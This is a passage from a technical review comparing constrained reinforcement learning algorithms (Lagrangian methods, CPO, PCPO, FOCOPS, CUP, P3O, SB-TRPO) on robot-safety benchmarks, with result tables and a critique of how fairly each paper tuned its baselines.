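|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 / 1.132 | 1.436 / 0.975 | 1.158 / 0.909 | 0.688 / 1.513 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.240 / 0.026 | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.000 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
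| CPO | 0.784 / 0.593 | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

If PPO's cost on a task were 100, the overall violations would correspond to a cost of about 26 for TRPO-Lag, 27 for PPO-Lag and 69 for CPO. The Lagrangian methods were close to the limit, and CPO was far over it.

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but Ray and colleagues still preferred the Lagrangian methods because they rank every feasible agent above every infeasible one. This rule is harsh, but it makes sense here because reward and cost rise together in these environments, so an algorithm can always earn more by ignoring the limit, as PPO and TRPO do. CPO's return of 0.784 therefore doesn't show that it learned the constrained task better. TRPO-Lag had a higher return than PPO-Lag, but also a slightly higher cost rate.

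The cost rates are also relevant to the 2017 complaint about safety during training. Over all of training, the cost rate was 0.245 times PPO's for PPO-Lag, 0.265 times for TRPO-Lag and 0.646 times for CPO. Because a cost rate is an average, the Lagrangian methods may still have had spikes like those Achiam and colleagues saw, but they took far fewer unsafe steps in total than CPO.

Ray and colleagues state that their result contradicts the 2017 paper. In its announcement, OpenAI called the findings preliminary, but also described Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) accepts the reversal and attributes it to CPO's approximation errors, which stop it from meeting the limit on harder tasks. Achiam then turns to the PID-Lagrangian method as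 a way to combine the reliability of Lagrangian methods with CPO's fast adaptation.

The approximation-error explanation is plausible, but Ray and colleagues inferred it from the results and did not test it separately. Small samples may also have contributed. In the 2017 experiments, each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps and most episodes were short, so CPO estimated its cost from about 200 episodes for the ant and more than 3,000 for the point robot in Gather. On Safety Gym, it had 30 episodes per update for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo. But noise should produce errors in both directions, so noise alone can't easily explain why CPO stayed above the limit.

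### What Doggo does to the averages

PPO-Lag's compliance with the cost limit on Doggo means very little, because its return was 0.0 and the robot made no progress on its tasks. TRPO-Lag did hardly better, with a return of 0.054. A robot that stood still in a safe place would get much the same scores, and the study's rule would rank it above CPO.

CPO did badly on Doggo too. It earned about half of PPO's reward and exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO did. Compared with TRPO, the algorithm it extends, CPO cut the excess cost by about 30% and lost about 20% of the reward. These results are not evidence that the Lagrangian methods succeeded, because no constrained method in the study learned to walk safely and do the task. Ray and colleagues say that these environments need better algorithms.

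The overall ranking doesn't depend on Doggo, though. Averaged over only the 12 Point and Car environments, TRPO-Lag has a return of 0.47 and a violation of 0.018, PPO-Lag has 0.36 and 0.029, and CPO has 0.90 and 0.357. CPO looks better than it did with Doggo included but is still well over the limit, while the Lagrangian methods now comply and earn a useful amount of reward.

It is unclear how good that reward is. On the nine harder level 2 environments, PPO-Lag's return averaged 0.126 and TRPO-Lag's 0.153, where 1 matches PPO's return. Since PPO earns its reward unsafely, it may be impossible for any safe agent to reach 1, and the study doesn't estimate the best return a safe agent could achieve. The Lagrangian agents could be close to that best return or far too cautious.

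### The missing failure predictor

Ray and colleagues tested CPO without the failure predictor used in the original 2017 version. That predictor learned to estimate upcoming danger and increased the cost accordingly, which left a margin for CPO's errors. Its horizon was 5 steps in the point robot's Circle task and 20 steps for the ant and humanoid.

Achiam and colleagues' own test suggests that the predictor mattered only modestly. CPO was already close to the limit without it, and adding it almost eliminated the remaining excess. The predictor corrected small errors on easy tasks, but it might not correct a violation of 0.593 on Safety Gym, where nobody in either study tried it.

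In 2019, Ray and colleagues gave every method the same limit of 25, so they did not test whether CPO with a stricter limit, set to offset its errors, would have ended at a cost of 25 with more reward than TRPO-Lag. Their result counts against plain CPO as a way of meeting a stated limit, but CPO with a safety margin might still make a better trade between reward and cost. A fair test would have to give the Lagrangian methods the same margin, as the 2017 paper did for PDO.

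### Hand-tuned settings

Ray and colleagues warn against taking their hand-tuned results as the best that any class of algorithm can do. They may have found good settings for the Lagrangian methods and poor ones for CPO. Achiam writes more generally in his thesis that reported gaps between deep learning methods often come from "subtle and undeclared differences in tuning".

CPO is sensitive to some of its settings. One sets the time horizon for estimating how much extra cost an action causes. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had to shorten this horizon for the ant and humanoid, because otherwise the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. They chose the value by trying three. A similarly poor setting could badly hurt CPO's results on a new set of tasks.

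Poor tuning is less likely to be the whole explanation because CPO's violation was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method, and the team included the person who had led CPO's development. Better settings might also have raised the Lagrangian methods' low returns. The 2019 study therefore supports a claim about particular hand-tuned versions of these algorithms, but does not establish that the Lagrangian approach is better in principle.

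### GUARD

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is a second comparison, from Carnegie Mellon University, with mostly new robots and tasks. It uses nine robots, including a drone, two robot arms, a hopper and a humanoid, and four tasks: reaching goals, pushing a ball, chasing moving targets, and defending an area from intruders. The robots must avoid either eight fixed hazards or eight "ghosts", which move towards them. The paper reports results for 45 combinations of robot, task and obstacle, 36 with hazards and nine with ghosts.

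GUARD builds every method on TRPO and does not include PPO-Lag. All methods share the same network sizes and training procedure, which makes it easier to attribute differences to how each one handles the constraint. Method-specific settings, such as the multiplier's learning rate, were tuned by hand. Most runs lasted 6 million steps, and those for the ant and walker lasted 30 million, with two seeds each. GUARD is not wholly independent of the earlier work, because its code builds partly on Safety Gym and on Spinning Up, Achiam's teaching library.

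Zhao and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods were the safest group and gave up reward when necessary, while CPO and PCPO kept their reward close to unconstrained TRPO's but were less safe, especially with complex robots. They point out that this matches the Safety Gym results. A third group, which corrects each unsafe action just before the robot takes it, worked only for simple robots.

TRPO-Lag had a lower final cost than CPO on 39 of the 45 tasks, including all nine with ghosts, but CPO had the higher reward on 43. Four of the six tasks where CPO had the lower cost used the drone, whose costs were small under every method.

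This table gives reward followed by cost on six tasks with hazards. TRPO-FAC is a Lagrangian variant whose multiplier depends on the robot's state.

| Task and robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lag | TRPO-FAC | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point | 26.2 / 7.5 | 25.5 / 2.5 | 27.0 / 2.2 | 25.9 / 3.2 |
| Goal, Ant | 59.4 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 60.2 / 8.1 |
| Goal, Humanoid | 11.7 / 8.2 | 6.1 / 7.7 | 10.1 / 8.3 | 12.0 / 6.1 |
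| Push, Ant | 13.4 / 9.5 | 1.2 / 1.6 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 12.7 / 7.6 |
| Chase, Walker | 0.49 / 7.7 | −0.09 / 2.5 | −0.04 / 2.7 | 0.74 / 10.5 |
| Defense, Walker | 63.0 / 52.2 | −221.9 / 0.8 | −183.6 / 1.7 | 32.1 / 14.8 |

On Goal with the point robot, TRPO-Lag cut TRPO's cost by two thirds and lost almost no reward. On Defense with the walker, it cut the cost from 52 to under 1, but the robot stopped doing the task. TRPO-Lag's reward was negative on seven of the nine Chase tasks, while TRPO's was negative on one. As with Doggo, a low cost can mean either that the robot has learned to be careful or that it has learned very little.

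GUARD's results are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, and neither TRPO-Lag nor CPO reached it on any task. By Safety Gym's rule, both methods were infeasible on every task, so the study compares how much each reduced cost, not how well it met an achievable limit.

A limit of zero also means that the multiplier in TRPO-Lag can never decrease, because cost can't be negative. With GUARD's multiplier learning rate of 0.005, a steady cost of 5 would add 0.025 to the multiplier at each update, or 5 over a standard run of 200 updates. Cost would then count five times as much as reward. A penalty that only grows would likely lead to low costs and collapsing rewards, so GUARD probably overstates both how safe TRPO-Lag is and how much reward it gives up, compared with a run at a limit of 25.

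The CPO results are stranger, because CPO's final cost was higher than unconstrained TRPO's on ten of the 45 tasks. When the limit is zero, any cost is a violation, and under CPO's formulas every update should be directed at lowering the cost. CPO's estimates of the cost gradient may have been very poor, or the code may have had a fault, but GUARD includes no experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. GUARD's results agree with those of 2019, but they are weaker evidence against CPO as an algorithm than the count of 39 out of 45 suggests.

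### A multiplier that depends on the state

An ordinary Lagrangian method has one multiplier for the whole task, so it penalises cost as heavily in open space as beside a hazard. TRPO-FAC, based on Feasible Actor Critic, trains a second network to choose a multiplier for each state. In principle, the penalty can be high where the robot is in danger and low elsewhere, so the robot should lose less reward.

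Zhao and colleagues found that CPO earned more reward than TRPO-Lag on average in every type of task, with somewhat higher costs in all but Defense. Across the 45 individual tasks, CPO had the higher reward on 36 and the higher cost on 32. On Goal with the ant, it earned a reward of 48.3 against TRPO-Lag's 35.0, but its cost was twice as high. It had both higher reward and lower cost on ten tasks, including Goal with the point robot and hazards.

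For the most part, then, the state-dependent multiplier gave a different balance between reward and cost. The state-dependence may not have caused this difference, because the two methods also used different multiplier learning rates, 0.0001 for TRPO-FAC and 0.005 for TRPO-Lag. A penalty that grows more slowly would also leave the agent with more reward and more cost.

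## Papers that report beating Lagrangian baselines

At least four of the papers that introduced PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP, P3O and the newer SB-TRPO report that the new method beat a Lagrangian baseline, the opposite of what Safety Gym and GUARD found. Several of them explain that Lagrangian methods are very sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate, and that good settings are hard to find. If so, the results depend heavily on how thoroughly each team tuned those settings.

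### PCPO

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Gather and Circle, the tasks from the first CPO experiments, with a point robot and an ant. They added two traffic problems. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and may hold a light red for at most seven seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it steers autonomous cars through a merge without slowing human drivers for more than ten seconds.

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" (PCPO) reports 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than the best existing methods, averaged over its test tasks. At the same reward, PCPO had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO on Circle with the point robot and 15 times less on Gather. It still outperformed CPO when each update used only 500 steps of experience, 1% of the usual amount.

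These numbers are mostly about CPO, which Yang and colleagues treat as their main baseline. Their Lagrangian baseline is PDO, the older name for TRPO-Lag, and they plot it only for the point robot's two tasks. They leave it out of the other four plots "for clarity", so readers cannot check PDO's results on those tasks against the claim that only PCPO met the constraint on every task. On Circle, PDO's cost fluctuated, which they attribute to a multiplier that could not adjust quickly enough. They add that too high a learning rate would make the agent too cautious, but their list of settings omits the rate they used.

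Yang and colleagues also ran PDO with a fixed multiplier. This version came close to the limit and earned slightly more reward than PDO itself. A learned multiplier that had settled at the right value should do about as well as a good fixed one, so this result is weak evidence that PDO's multiplier had not settled. However, the fixed version may have earned its extra reward by going slightly over the limit.

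Yang and colleagues present PCPO as needing no tuning, but users must still choose how the projection measures distance, and that choice affected the results. On Grid, the version that uses KL divergence violated the constraint more than unconstrained TRPO did. They attribute this to an ill-conditioned H matrix.

### FOCOPS

Of these papers, the one on FOCOPS has the best evidence against Lagrangian baselines. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPO and FOCOPS on six speed-limit tasks and two Circle tasks, with ten seeds each. In the speed-limit tasks, the cost is the robot's speed summed over the episode, and the limit is half the cost that unconstrained PPO incurs after a million steps. Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks instead assign a cost of 1 to each step above a set speed.

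The table gives reward followed by cost.

| Task (cost limit) | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.12) | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah (151.99) | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
| Hopper (82.75) | 1,434 / 81.3 | 750 / 87.6 | 1,953 / 81.8 |
| Humanoid (20.14) | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
| Swimmer (24.52) | 29.7 / 24.7 | 21.2 / 28.6 | 31.9 / 25.3 |
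| Walker2d (81.89) | 2,074 / 81.7 | 1,153 / 80.8 | 2,486 / 81.3 |
| Ant Circle (50) | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 | 966 / 49.9 |
| Humanoid Circle (50) | 1,025 / 50.3 | 698 / 49.6 | 1,106 / 49.9 |

FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lag on all eight tasks, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap only on Swimmer. TRPO-Lag earned slightly more than FOCOPS on HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit by nearly 9%. FOCOPS also slightly exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, so it would fail a strict feasibility rule on those two tasks. These excesses are small enough to be noise, and Zhang and colleagues claim only approximate compliance.

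They also ran the best feasible agent from each method on ten new seeds. FOCOPS still had the highest reward on five of the six speed-limit tasks, but its agents exceeded the limit on three of them, by about 2% on Ant, 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Humanoid.

Unlike the other teams, Zhang and colleagues describe how they tuned the baselines. They tried six caps on the multiplier (1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and no cap) for FOCOPS, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, and used the best setting for each. They kept the multiplier's learning rate at 0.01 throughout. With plain updates at that rate, a cost 100 above the limit raises the multiplier by 1 in a single update, which would take PPO-Lag's multiplier from zero to its chosen cap of 1. Tuning the cap was therefore sensible, but a slower rate might also have helped, and they didn't try one.

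Zhang and colleagues say that none of the three methods is especially sensitive to the cap. Their results support this for FOCOPS but not for the baselines. Averaged over the six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lag's normalised return was 0.66 with a cap of 1 and 0.55 with no cap, at almost the same cost. TRPO-Lag's return fell from 0.61 to 0.48, though its cost at a cap of 1 was too high on some tasks. FOCOPS stayed between 0.71 and 0.74. This is an advantage for FOCOPS, since a user who chooses the cap badly loses little. But PPO-Lag did best at the lowest cap they tried, so it might have done better with an even lower one.

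The gap between the methods also looks smaller in these runs. With the caps that Zhang and colleagues chose, PPO-Lag's average return was 0.66, about 10% less than FOCOPS's 0.73. On Humanoid, PPO-Lag earned 0.73 and FOCOPS 0.87, whereas in the main results FOCOPS earned nearly ten times as much as PPO-Lag. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy between the two Humanoid results. The runs with different caps lasted a million steps, and the main Humanoid runs may have been longer, in which case most of the gap developed late in training.

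Zhang and colleagues also tuned FOCOPS more than the baselines. They tuned its temperature, a setting the baselines don't have, and for the Circle tasks they changed both the temperature and the limit on policy change. The only changes to the baselines were the new batch sizes and discount factor that every method used. The extra tuning may have contributed to FOCOPS's 52% lead over PPO-Lag on Ant Circle, but nobody reran the baselines to check.

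### CUP and P3O

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, argue for CUP mainly on theoretical grounds. CPO and PCPO replace the true objective and constraint with simpler convex approximations, and according to the paper, nobody had shown how large the resulting error could be. CUP avoids those approximations. The paper also extends CPO's worst-case bounds to generalised advantage estimation, which most implementations already used to reduce noise in advantage estimates.

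This is an argument against CPO and PCPO more than against PPO-Lag, which doesn't use convex approximations either. CUP does have a worst-case guarantee, which PPO-Lag lacks. But one form of the bound behind that guarantee contains a term that grows with the number of possible states and disappears only at the setting where the bound reduces to CPO's. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so that form of the bound gives no useful guarantee on the benchmark tasks.

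The CUP paper's abstract claims good results on both reward and safety against "a comprehensive list of safe RL baselines", but gives no figures. Jiaming Ji, a joint first author, later led the Safety-Gymnasium project.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes Lagrangian methods as hard to use in practice because they are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. It reports that its method, P3O, beat PPO-Lag, CPO and FOCOPS on both reward and constraint satisfaction. The single-constraint tests used Circle with a cost limit of 50 and Gather with a limit of 0.5, with five seeds for each method. Another task had separate limits for two kinds of obstacle, and a fourth had several agents acting at once.

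Zhang and colleagues built P3O and FOCOPS with the same implementation tricks on OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, which already included PPO-Lag. Differences between libraries are therefore less likely to explain P3O's lead.

Zhang and colleagues claim that κ, P3O's fixed penalty weight, is easy to set, but their experiments support this better than their theory does. κ has to be at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier, yet they also prove that the worst-case approximation error grows in proportion to κ. The user therefore wants a value that is high enough but not much higher, and finding it is much the same problem as finding a good multiplier. Zhang and colleagues point to their normalised advantages and report stable learning over a wide range of values. This is a reasonable answer, but the same normalisation could also make a multiplier easier to set.

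### SB-TRPO and the goal of zero cost

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a limit on average cost suits wear and tear or battery use, but not collisions with people. If any violation is a catastrophe, a limit of 25 permits catastrophes, so they set the limit at zero.

Wagner and colleagues also argue that existing methods do badly when the cost limit is zero. Whenever CPO can't reach zero cost in one update, it goes into recovery and ignores reward. They give an example in which a robot must pass through a risky state to reach the reward. The robot could learn to act safely there, but CPO never makes it more likely to enter the state, because doing so raises the cost while any risk remains. The robot stays safe but doesn't learn to reach the reward.

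SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available. It computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them with just enough weight on the cost step to meet that target. In the earlier two-parameter example, CPO's recovery step lowers the cost by 10 and the reward by 4. With β at 0.75, SB-TRPO lowers the cost by 7.5 and the reward by 2.75.

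TRPO-Lag can do better in the same example. With λ at 0.74, it also lowers the cost by 7.5 but loses only 1.0 in reward. With λ at 35, its step is almost the same as CPO's recovery step. Keeping λ near 0.74 is difficult, and SB-TRPO has an advantage here. Its β is a fraction, so it means the same thing whatever the scale of the rewards, while the right λ changes from task to task.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten baselines on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest level of the navigation tasks. For the new goal, they introduced safety probability, which is the share of episodes without a violation, and safe reward, which is the average return when episodes with a violation count as zero. The table gives safe reward, safety probability and average cost, in that order.

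| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, Car | 7.5 / 0.99 / 0.28 | 7.5 / 0.86 / 22 | 11 / 0.81 / 18 |
| Push, Point | 0.33 / 0.79 / 8.0 | −0.29 / 0.59 / 27 | −0.49 / 0.78 / 9.3 |
| Push, Car | 0.38 / 0.71 / 14 | −0.13 / 0.65 / 34 | −0.19 / 0.89 / 6.3 |
| Goal, Point | 1.6 / 0.68 / 18 | 1.3 / 0.47 / 42 | 0.09 / 0.79 / 17 |
| Goal, Car | 1.4 / 0.66 / 18 | 1.2 / 0.45 / 54 | 0.23 / 0.75 / 16 |
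| Hopper velocity | 860 / 1.0 / 0.0003 | 510 / 0.58 / 2.9 | 72 / 0.60 / 2.1 |
| Swimmer velocity | 48 / 0.98 / 0.87 | 18 / 0.57 / 6.5 | 1.3 / 0.33 / 6.3 |

SB-TRPO had a higher safety probability than PPO-Lag on every task and at least as much safe reward. Its reward advantage on the two Goal tasks is small compared with the variation between seeds, but its safety advantage is clearer. TRPO-Lag was often safer than SB-TRPO on the navigation tasks but got almost no reward on them, except on Circle, where it got more safe reward than SB-TRPO.

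No method met the target on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO's agents committed a violation in about a third of their Goal episodes, with an average cost of 18. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend additional safeguards for deployment. When returns are negative, an agent can also improve its safe reward by committing a violation, because episodes with violations score zero.

The change of goal can reverse a ranking. On Swimmer, P3O earned more than twice SB-TRPO's ordinary reward (110 against 49) at a lower average cost (0.22 against 0.87), so it ranks higher if the goal is to limit average cost. SB-TRPO ranks higher if the goal is to avoid any violation, because 98% of its episodes were free of violations, compared with 88% of P3O's.

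Lagrangian methods also weren't designed for a zero cost limit, under which the multiplier λ can never fall, as in GUARD. Wagner and colleagues used SafePO's default settings for λ. If the cost stays roughly constant, these settings make λ pass 1 after roughly 29 of the 1,000 updates and reach about 35 by the end, when reward has a weight of about 3% in the combined objective. λ would end up lower if the cost fell during training, because Adam's steps would shrink. TRPO-Lag's low rewards in navigation are what one would expect from such a large penalty.

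Wagner and colleagues write that a multiplier that can only increase makes performance "highly sensitive to initialisation". Yet they ran each Lagrangian baseline with only one initial multiplier value and one multiplier learning rate, both defaults, and their list of settings includes no cap on the multiplier. In the FOCOPS experiments, a cap made a substantial difference to PPO-Lag even though its multiplier could also decrease.

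### How each team set its baselines

The table compares the Lagrangian baselines in four of the papers. Entries marked "supplement" are settings that the P3O paper leaves to its supplement. CUP has no column because the claim in its abstract doesn't specify a Lagrangian baseline or a margin.

| | PCPO | FOCOPS | P3O | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian baselines | PDO, on 2 of 6 tasks | PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, on all 8 tasks | PPO-Lag | PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPPO-PID and RCPO, on all 7 tasks |
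| Code | Written in rllab, an older research library | Adapted from public PPO and TRPO code | Safety Starter Agents for P3O and FOCOPS; source of PPO-Lag runs not stated | SafePO |
| Multiplier's learning rate | Not reported | 0.01, not tuned | Supplement | 0.035 for PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag (default) |
| Search for the baseline | Not reported | Six caps | Supplement | None; defaults |
| Search for the new method | Two projection distances | The same six caps, plus temperature | Range of κ | β from 0.6 to 0.9, and two ways of estimating advantages |
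| Seeds | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost limit | 5 (Circle), 0.1 (Gather) | Half of PPO's cost (speed tasks), 50 (Circle) | 50 (Circle), 0.5 (Gather) | 0 |
| Training steps | Total not reported | 10 million (Circle); total for main speed runs not stated | Supplement | 20 million |

RCPO, in the last column, is an early Lagrangian method that updates its multiplier more slowly than its policy.

The table doesn't show whether a baseline's code was correct, and neither do the formulas in two of the papers. The PCPO paper and the appendix to the FOCOPS paper print the Lagrangian objective with a plus sign before the cost term, which would reward the agent for being unsafe. The mistake is probably only in the text, since baselines trained that way would be unlikely to finish near their limits, as the FOCOPS baselines did.

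None of the four original comparisons used Safety-Gymnasium's usual cost limit of 25. FOCOPS's tasks most resemble the velocity tasks but use a different cost, and SB-TRPO used Safety-Gymnasium but changed the limit. These papers therefore can't directly refute the Safety Gym result, though they can show that Lagrangian methods lose in other settings.

### Undertuned, unreported or equally tuned

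The PDO baseline in the PCPO paper is the clearest case of unreported tuning. Yang and colleagues don't state PDO's learning rate, and they may have searched for it carefully or used the first one that ran. PDO's unsteady cost on Circle could come from a badly chosen rate, but it is also consistent with their view that no fixed rate works well. Because the rate is missing and PDO is tested on only two simple tasks, the paper is weak evidence about Lagrangian methods in general, though its evidence against CPO is much stronger.

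The FOCOPS paper comes closest to equal tuning effort. It ran the same search for all three methods over the only shared setting it tuned, and published the results for every value. FOCOPS was tuned more overall, but the extra search seems unlikely to explain its whole advantage. In the sensitivity runs, FOCOPS had an average return of at least 0.70 for six of the ten temperatures tried, while PPO-Lag's best was 0.66. FOCOPS therefore probably did beat a reasonably tuned PPO-Lag on these tasks, by about a tenth at a million steps. A lower cap or a slower multiplier could still narrow that gap.

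We can't place P3O's claim in any of these categories from its main set-up alone. Shared code is a good sign, but we can't tell from it whether Zhang, Shen and colleagues searched as widely for PPO-Lag's multiplier settings as for κ.

To show that a baseline is undertuned, someone has to rerun it with other settings and get clearly better results. None of the papers does this fully for its own baseline, but SB-TRPO has a partial test. Wagner and colleagues reran four baselines with a cost limit of 15 on four tasks and scored them by the same zero-violation measures. The two Lagrangian methods among them, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, produced these results (safe reward, then safety probability):

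| Task | TRPO-Lag, limit 0 | TRPO-Lag, limit 15 | RCPO, limit 0 | RCPO, limit 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, Car | 11 / 0.81 | 6.8 / 0.44 | 10 / 0.90 | 9.4 / 0.61 | 7.5 / 0.99 |
| Push, Point | −0.49 / 0.78 | 0.29 / 0.64 | −0.48 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Goal, Point | 0.09 / 0.79 | −0.18 / 0.82 | −0.01 / 0.85 | 1.0 / 0.71 | 1.6 / 0.68 |
| Swimmer velocity | 1.3 / 0.33 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 0.67 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 48 / 0.98 |

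Wagner and colleagues read this as a warning against tuning the limit. On Circle and Swimmer, the baselines used up their allowance and became much less safe without earning more reward. But for RCPO on Goal, the looser limit turned a useless agent into one with almost two thirds of SB-TRPO's safe reward and a slightly higher safety probability. On Push, both Lagrangian methods went from negative safe reward to roughly SB-TRPO's level, though they were less safe. At least on Goal and Push, the zero-limit runs don't show the best a Lagrangian method can do on Wagner and colleagues' own measures.

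The failures on Circle and Swimmer are less informative. In an appendix, Wagner and colleagues estimate that progress in learning requires a violation of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, 10 on Push with the point robot, and well below 1 on the Circle and velocity tasks. A limit of 15 is therefore far too loose for Circle and Swimmer by their own estimate. They didn't try a limit of 0.5 on either task, and they didn't rerun PPO-Lag at all.

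### The defence of library defaults

Wagner and colleagues could reply that the defaults of a well-known library are the fairest available standard. The defaults are public, and the paper gives the command that reruns the whole comparison. Because another group chose the settings, the team can't be accused of picking bad ones for its rivals. The defaults also applied to all ten baselines, and Lagrangian methods weren't the only ones to perform poorly. On the Goal task with the point robot, FOCOPS had an average cost of 88 and CUP 110, compared with 42 for PPO-Lag.

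The compute needed for tuning is also a fair point in these papers' favour. Testing eleven methods on seven tasks with five seeds takes 385 runs, or 7.7 billion steps. Trying six multiplier caps for one baseline on the same tasks and seeds would take another 4.2 billion steps, and few university groups could do that for every method.

This defence works well when the new experiment resembles the one for which the library's developers chose their settings, but it works much less well here. SafePO's main results use a cost limit of 25, under which a multiplier that has grown too large can come down again. With a limit of zero it can't, so a learning rate that was harmless before can ruin the run. Published defaults make a result easy to reproduce, but a result from tuned settings is just as reproducible if the paper reports them, as the FOCOPS paper does.

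The new method relied less on defaults. Wagner and colleagues chose β = 0.75 for every task after a light search. They also gave SB-TRPO 50 iterations to approximate H⁻¹ and up to 100 attempts to find an acceptable step length, compared with 15 of each for TRPO-Lag. These choices may not matter much, but a reader could easily mistake any effect they have for the effect of the new update rule.

The SB-TRPO paper's best defense of its comparison is that β hardly needed tuning. As β varies from 0.6 to 0.9, SB-TRPO's results lie along a nearly straight line that trades reward for safety, and the baselines mostly fall below that line. But each baseline is a single point at one setting, or two points where the paper also reports a cost limit of 15. Varying a Lagrangian method's cap, learning rate or cost limit would trace a line too. Drawing that line for PPO-Lag or RCPO alone, with as many settings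 as β received, would take far less work than tuning all ten baselines and would be a much fairer test of SB-TRPO's claim.

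## The case that no method wins overall

Benchmark developers have less stake in which method wins than researchers introducing their own, because most of the algorithms that benchmark developers run are other people's. Two groups of benchmark developers have published large comparisons since 2023: the Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe, and a group at Eindhoven University of Technology with a much faster suite named CRAX. Their results favour different methods, and some seem to contradict each other.

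### Eight methods on 20 navigation tasks

Ji and colleagues used SafePO to train eight constrained methods on the 20 first-level navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium. Half of the methods are Lagrangian: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPPO-PID and RCPO.

The table below totals their results. A method has the best result on a task if it earned the highest return among the methods that stayed within the cost limit. The last two columns give normalised return and normalised cost, averaged over the 20 tasks.

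| Method | Tasks within the limit | Best results | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 14 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| TRPO-Lag | 8 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| RCPO | 7 | 4 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| CPO | 8 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| CUP | 11 | 2 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.66 |

PPO-Lag stayed within the cost limit most often and is the only method whose average cost was below it. CUP stayed within the limit second most often, but its violations were larger, with costs more than five times the limit on Button with the Car and Racecar robots. No method met the limit on Button with Racecar, so that task has no best result.

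The Lagrangian methods together have 14 of the 19 best results. If all eight methods were equally good, one would expect nine or ten, so this is some evidence that Lagrangian methods are better as a group. It is much weaker evidence for any one Lagrangian method, because none has more than four best results and CPO has three. A user has to choose one method in advance, and none is a reliable choice across all 20 tasks.

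Some of the best results also earned little or no reward. On Button with the Point robot, CPPO-PID was the only method within the limit, and its reward was slightly below zero. PPO-Lag's best result on Button with Car was a normalised return of 0.01. The harder second level, reported in the paper's appendix, has more cases like these. On Goal with the ant, the best feasible method was TRPO-Lag, which earned 4.4, compared with 86 for unconstrained PPO. FOCOPS has no best results at the first level but at least three at the second, including Goal with Car, where it earned about a tenth of PPO's reward.

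### CPO against TRPO-Lag

Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, PPO-Lag beats CPO on ten of the 20 first-level tasks and loses on six. Neither meets the limit on the other four. This looks like a milder version of the Safety Gym result, but PPO-Lag and CPO differ in their base algorithms (PPO and TRPO, respectively) as well as in how they handle the constraint.

TRPO-Lag is a closer match for CPO. SafePO gives the two methods the same batch size, the same limit on policy change and the same number of iterations for approximating H⁻¹. They performed almost equally well. Each met the cost limit on eight tasks, and their average returns and costs were close. TRPO-Lag ranked higher on six tasks and CPO on five, and both exceeded the cost limit on the remaining nine.

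That is a big change from 2019, when CPO's normalised violation on Safety Gym was more than 30 times TRPO-Lag's. Different implementations may be part of the reason, since SafePO's version of CPO stays much closer to the limit than OpenAI's on the four navigation tasks where Ji and colleagues compared them. The results on these 20 tasks give little support to the claim that a learned multiplier enforces a limit better than solving a constrained problem at each update, as CPO does.

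The base algorithm seems to matter more for reward. TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and PCPO use second-order updates, and their returns average 0.63. The other four methods use ordinary gradient steps and average 0.35, at about the same average cost. Ji and colleagues note that second-order methods did better on the navigation tasks and worse on the velocity tasks.

Part of this gap comes from Circle, where the results look odd. With the Point robot, PPO-Lag, CUP and FOCOPS had returns between 0.82 and 0.86, while the other five methods had returns between 1.33 and 1.72. With Car, the same three methods had returns of about 0.8, and the other five had 1.41 or more. A split this clean could come from a difference in how the runs were set up, though Ji and colleagues don't mention one. Without the five Circle tasks, both averages are lower, but the second-order methods still lead, 0.51 to 0.20.

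### The velocity tasks

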